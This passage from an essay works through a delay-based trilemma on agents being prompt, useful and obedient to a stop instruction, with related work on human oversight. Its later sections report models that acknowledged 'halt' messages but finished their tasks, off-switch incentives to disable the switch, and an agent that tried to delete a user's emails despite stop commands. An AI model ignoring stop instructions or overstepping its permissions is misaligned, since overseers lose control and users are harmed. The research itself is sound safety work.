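Distortion bounds replace Arrow's yes-or-no result with a number that designers can use to compare methods, much as latency bounds do for CAP. But Golab derived CAP from a latency bound, while the distortion bound doesn't imply Arrow's theorem. The distortion bound doesn't require a group ranking, and it adds utilities, which Arrow's rules don't use. Utilities are also harder to measure than latency. The coffee study used ratings, but one person's 8 out of 10 may not mean the same as another's.

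### Complete rankings and rare failures

All three impossibility results rely on complete rankings. A proxy that ranks every randomized policy can't safely leave out even one distinction, an agent that ranks every possible life is almost never neutral about shutdown, and a group that has to rank every set of options ends up with a dictator. Avoiding these results involves ranking less, by limiting the set of policies, leaving some lives unranked, or replacing the group's ranking with a lottery.

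The theorems also have the form "for every system there is a run". They prove the existence of a reversed pair of policies, a situation in which an agent would interfere with its button, or a population that a method serves badly. People who worry about AI usually also want to know how often such cases arise and how much damage they do. The safe horizon and the distortion bound limit the worst-case damage, but estimating how often the worst case happens requires data about real training runs, agents and users.

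## A worked example: obeying the latest instruction, acting promptly, being useful

Thornley's theorems concern agents with a motive to interfere with their shutdown button. An agent with no such motive can still fail to stop in time, because instructions take time to arrive. This suggests an informal trilemma in which an AI agent can't be prompt, useful and always obedient to its overseer. Nobody seems to have published this trilemma. It is an original example, small enough to state exactly, prove, refute in a weaker form and use for design.

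### From the slogan to definitions

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices and a manager oversees the agent. The manager may issue a "stop" at any time, for example after discovering a fraud. Each message between the manager and the agent takes between 0 and d to arrive, and neither of them controls the delay. Payment requests come from suppliers, who know nothing about the manager's instructions. When a request reaches the agent at time t, the agent either pays or declines, and it can't reverse its decision.

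- **Prompt:** The agent pays or declines by time t + τ.
- **Useful:** The agent pays if the manager never issues a stop.
- **Obedient with staleness s:** The agent doesn't pay if the manager issued a stop at least s before t.

An agent with a small τ acts quickly, and one with a small s is nearly up to date. If the manager issues a stop after t − s, the definitions allow either decision.

The agent can use any method. It may have a perfect clock, ask the manager questions and receive regular reports.

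### Why s + τ must be at least d

Suppose an agent has all three properties and s + τ is less than d. Consider two runs in which every message takes the full time d.

1. The manager never issues a stop. A request arrives at t, and the agent pays by t + τ.
2. The manager issues a stop at t − s, and everything else is the same. The stop arrives at t − s + d, which is after t + τ.

The agent receives the same messages in both runs up to its deadline, because the manager's messages before the stop are identical and anything sent afterwards, including answers to the agent's questions, arrives too late. So the agent also pays in the second run, even though the manager sent the stop a time s before the request arrived. This contradicts obedience, so s + τ must be at least d.

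This is Gilbert and Lynch's argument, with the stop instruction replacing the write in Oslo. Randomizing the agent's choice doesn't help, because an agent that pays with probability 99% in the first run pays with the same probability in the second.

Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, gives a general principle behind such results. If a condition must hold whenever an agent performs an action, the agent must know that it holds when it acts. Here the condition is that the manager had issued no stop by t − s. An agent that has heard nothing can know this only if any such stop would have arrived by now.

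### Waiting until the deadline

A simple rule achieves the bound. The agent waits until t + τ, declines if a stop has arrived by then, and otherwise pays. The rule is prompt, and it is useful because no stop can arrive if the manager never issues one. With s = d − τ, a stop issued at t − s or earlier arrives no later than t − (d − τ) + d = t + τ, so the agent declines. No rule can do better, because the lower bound excludes any smaller s.

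If messages take up to 10 minutes and the agent has to decide within 2 minutes, s is 8 minutes. For a request that arrives at noon, other deadlines give these results:

| Wait, τ | Staleness, s | The agent decides at | It obeys every stop issued by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 10 minutes | 12:00 | 11:50 |
| 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 12:02 | 11:52 |
| 10 minutes | 0 minutes | 12:10 | 12:00 |
| 15 minutes | −5 minutes | 12:15 | 12:05 |

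In the last row s is negative, so the agent also obeys stops issued up to five minutes after the request. But in every row, the agent may be unaware of a stop issued in the 10 minutes before its decision. Waiting gives older stops time to arrive, but newer ones may still be in transit when the wait ends, so only a faster channel shortens this 10-minute gap.

The bound, written as τ ≥ d − s, has the same form as the CAL theorem, in which the wait is at least latency minus inconsistency.

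The guarantee is for the worst case. With a 2-minute wait, a stop issued at 11:53 may arrive at 12:03, a minute after the payment, but it may also arrive within seconds. If delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of one minute, a stop issued at 11:53 has about one chance in 8,000 of missing the 12:02 deadline, and one issued at 11:59 has a 5% chance. A company would have to measure its own delays to know which figures apply.

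### If messages can disappear

If the network can lose a message permanently, no finite s and τ are enough. Even if the manager issues a stop a year before the request, the network can lose the stop message, and the agent then can't distinguish this run from one without a stop.

*Timely Coordination in a Multi-Agent System* (2012) shows that if message delay has no limit, several agents can't guarantee that they will respond to an outside event within fixed times of one another.

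A weaker definition of usefulness makes the problem solvable again. Suppose the agent is required to pay only if the manager issues no stop and every message arrives within 10 minutes. The manager's computer can then send a dated confirmation every minute until the manager issues a stop. For a request at noon with a 2-minute wait, the agent pays only if it holds a confirmation dated later than 11:51. When both conditions hold, such a confirmation always arrives by 12:02. If the manager issued a stop by 11:51, no such confirmation exists, whatever messages the network loses. The agent can therefore miss only a stop issued less than 9 minutes before the request or after it. The limit is 9 minutes instead of 8 because confirmations are a minute apart, and any disagreement between the clocks adds to it.

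### Testing the definitions

Any two of the three properties are compatible. An agent that pays every invoice at once is prompt and useful. If there is no deadline, an agent that waits 10 minutes is useful and obeys every stop issued before the request. An agent that always declines is prompt and obedient, even if the network loses every message. Because of this trivial solution, an impossibility theorem without the usefulness condition would be false. The agent that requires a recent confirmation is a better example of combining promptness and obedience, because it pays whenever the network is working.

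The result depends heavily on what "obedient" means:

| The agent must not pay if | Can it also be prompt and useful? |
|---|---|
| a stop has already arrived | Yes, with no wait at all |
| the manager issued a stop at least s before the request | Yes, exactly when s + τ ≥ d |
| the manager issued a stop at any time before the payment | No, however long it waits |

The first row gives a counterexample to the slogan. An agent that pays at once unless it has received a stop has all three properties, even if messages are lost. Obedience here means following the latest instruction received, which is arguably its ordinary meaning, since nobody calls an employee disobedient for not following a letter that hasn't arrived.

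The last row is impossible whenever d is above zero. If the agent would pay at 12:10 without a stop, the manager can issue one at 12:09 that arrives at 12:19. They could agree that a stop takes effect only 10 minutes after the manager issues it, but that changes the requirement.

So the theorem is about how up to date the manager's control is. "Obedient" is a poor name for the middle row, because readers might conclude that prompt, useful agents have to defy their overseers. It would be more accurate to say that such agents can't always act on their overseer's latest instruction.

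An agent could also satisfy the first row by cutting its own connection, because it would then never receive a stop instruction to disobey. The setting closes this loophole by putting delays outside the agent's control. Thorstad likewise treats obeying a shutdown request and not preventing one as separate requirements, and the trilemma concerns only obeying.

If the manager can both issue and withdraw a stop, the instructions need sequence numbers. Otherwise, an old stop that arrives late could override a newer permission.

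### Earlier work on delayed instructions

The closest predecessor, *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing* (Krishnan, Niu and colleagues, 2008), is about access to shared documents. It deals with computers that store a copy of each user's permissions and refresh it from time to time. If an administrator removes a user between refreshes, the user's computer will go on opening documents until the next refresh. Krishnan and colleagues regard some staleness as inevitable and define limits on it. Under *weak* stale safety, the latest refresh must have authorised the action, but it may have taken place before the request. Under *strong* stale safety, a refresh that takes place after the request must authorise the action. Stricter versions also limit the time from the refresh to the action, which corresponds to s + τ, and from the request to the action, which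 corresponds to τ.

These are all safety properties, so a computer that refuses every request satisfies them. The conflict appears only when someone adds a usefulness condition and a message delay.

Control engineers have studied delayed commands in more detail. *Overview of Networked Control with Imperfect Communication Channels* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) surveys systems in which a supervising program observes a machine and sends it commands over an unreliable network. Researchers commonly assume a known limit on delay and treat any later message as lost. They have found exact conditions under which a supervisor can enforce a specification despite the delays. Without a limit, some questions become undecidable, such as whether two controllers can together meet certain requirements for responding. This theory needs a model of the machine and a specification written in advance, but a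 manager may order a stop for a reason nobody anticipated.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) studies late observations instead of late commands. The shield is a program that overrides a driving agent's unsafe actions. In the paper's model, a pedestrian can move one metre in each half-second step, so with a delay of three steps the pedestrian may be three metres from where the shield last detected them. The shield allows for every possible position and brakes earlier when the delay is longer. In simulated driving it prevented every collision between cars, but it often braked for dangers that never materialised, so in the trilemma's terms it gives up some usefulness to stay safe.

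The best-known formal models of human oversight leave out delay. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) studies whether a robot that can act, switch itself off, or wait while a human decides whether to switch it off has a reason to wait. If it waits, the human's answer always comes before the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the human and the AI see different parts of the situation, the AI may have an incentive to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on this game and penalises first moves that permanently remove future options. But the bound s + τ ≥ d would still apply to an agent with ideal incentives, because incentives don't make messages arrive sooner.

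### Wait, decline or undo

A designer who can't reduce d has to decide where to accept the loss. One option is to make the agent wait. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a system that records agents' permissions on a blockchain. A trade waits 64 blocks before it goes through, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. In the paper's example, an agent submits a $50,000 trade and its owner revokes its permission 5 blocks later. The revocation becomes final at block 25, so the system rejects the trade. With τ = 64 and d = 20, s is −44, so the owner has about 44 blocks after the agent submits the trade to change her mind. If she revokes at block 50, the revocation becomes final at block 70, which may be too late. The paper warns that the wait must exceed the delay by a margin, not just on average.

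An agent can wait for a decision on one action without delaying everything else. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends software that traces which planned actions depend on that action and continues with the rest.

The agent could also decline by default and pay only with a recent confirmation. To meet the strong version of stale safety, it could ask the manager after each request, which may take 20 minutes because the question and the answer may take 10 minutes each. Waiting 10 minutes for a stop also gives an s of zero, but only if the network can't lose the stop. Asking can take 10 minutes longer, but it protects against a lost stop.

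An agent that performs many small actions could also check in after a fixed number of them. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) considers an agent that makes 100 calls per second with a credential valid for 60 seconds. If the company revokes the credential just after issuing it, the agent can still make about 6,000 calls. If the agent needs a new credential after every 50 calls, it can make at most 50 after a revocation, however fast it works. This limits the number of unauthorised actions but not the harm, since a single call might delete a database. Renewals also slow the agent down. If each one takes 20 minutes, the agent makes only about 150 calls an hour.

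The remaining option is to act at once, but only where someone can undo the result. Suppose the bank lets the company cancel a transfer within 10 minutes of sending it. The agent can pay at noon and cancel if a stop issued by noon arrives by 12:10. This avoids the theorem by dropping its assumption that decisions are final. But the supplier can't rely on the money until 12:10, so the supplier now does part of the waiting instead of the agent.

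Many actions have no such window. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that rolling a system back requires a clearly defined safe state. Krishnan and colleagues add that other people may use a changed document before anyone can restore it, so they prefer the strong version for changes. An agent could combine the options by drafting an email at once, paying small invoices after two minutes, and asking for new confirmation before paying large ones.

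### What the theorem leaves out

The waiting rule works only if the agent follows it, and training may not ensure that. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) sent "halt" messages to models during a routine server check. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, never stopped in 40 trials. In the 20 trials where the message appeared in the conversation rather than in a command's output, they always acknowledged it but finished the task anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its trials. A program outside the model, which ended the session when it detected the message, worked in all 120 trials. This is a good reason to put the waiting rule in ordinary software.

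That software can fail too. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that none fully provided what their pause, cancel and timeout controls imply. In some cases, an action went ahead while another part of the same task was waiting for approval.

The theorem also treats payment as a single event under the agent's control. A real agent may pass the job to another service, which can complete it after the agent has stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, therefore treat an acknowledged cancellation as a request and not as proof that work has ended. Their protocol blocks late actions at the services that would carry them out. It reports whether the old authority has ended, or that this can't be determined. If a service offers no reliable way to check or block its pending work, the protocol can't certify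 that the authority has ended.

Instructions may be unclear as well. "Stop" could mean to finish the current payment, abandon it or reverse it. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the Act doesn't specify who may order a halt or what follows if the halt comes too late.

Sometimes an agent has to recognise for itself that it should stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests this with analytical tasks in which an earlier step may have failed. When the instructions said that a justified stop counted as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct stops rose from 23% to 79%. But the share of cases in which it correctly continued fell from 82% to 67%. This trade-off between restraint and usefulness involves no message delay, and the theorem does not cover it.

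The theorem also doesn't show that every late stop is unavoidable. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to ask before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, she reported that the agent lost this instruction when it condensed its conversation history, and that it tried to delete her emails despite repeated commands to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that she told her followers she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. If her commands reached the agent, it disobeyed instructions it had already received, and an agent can always obey those while still being prompt and useful.
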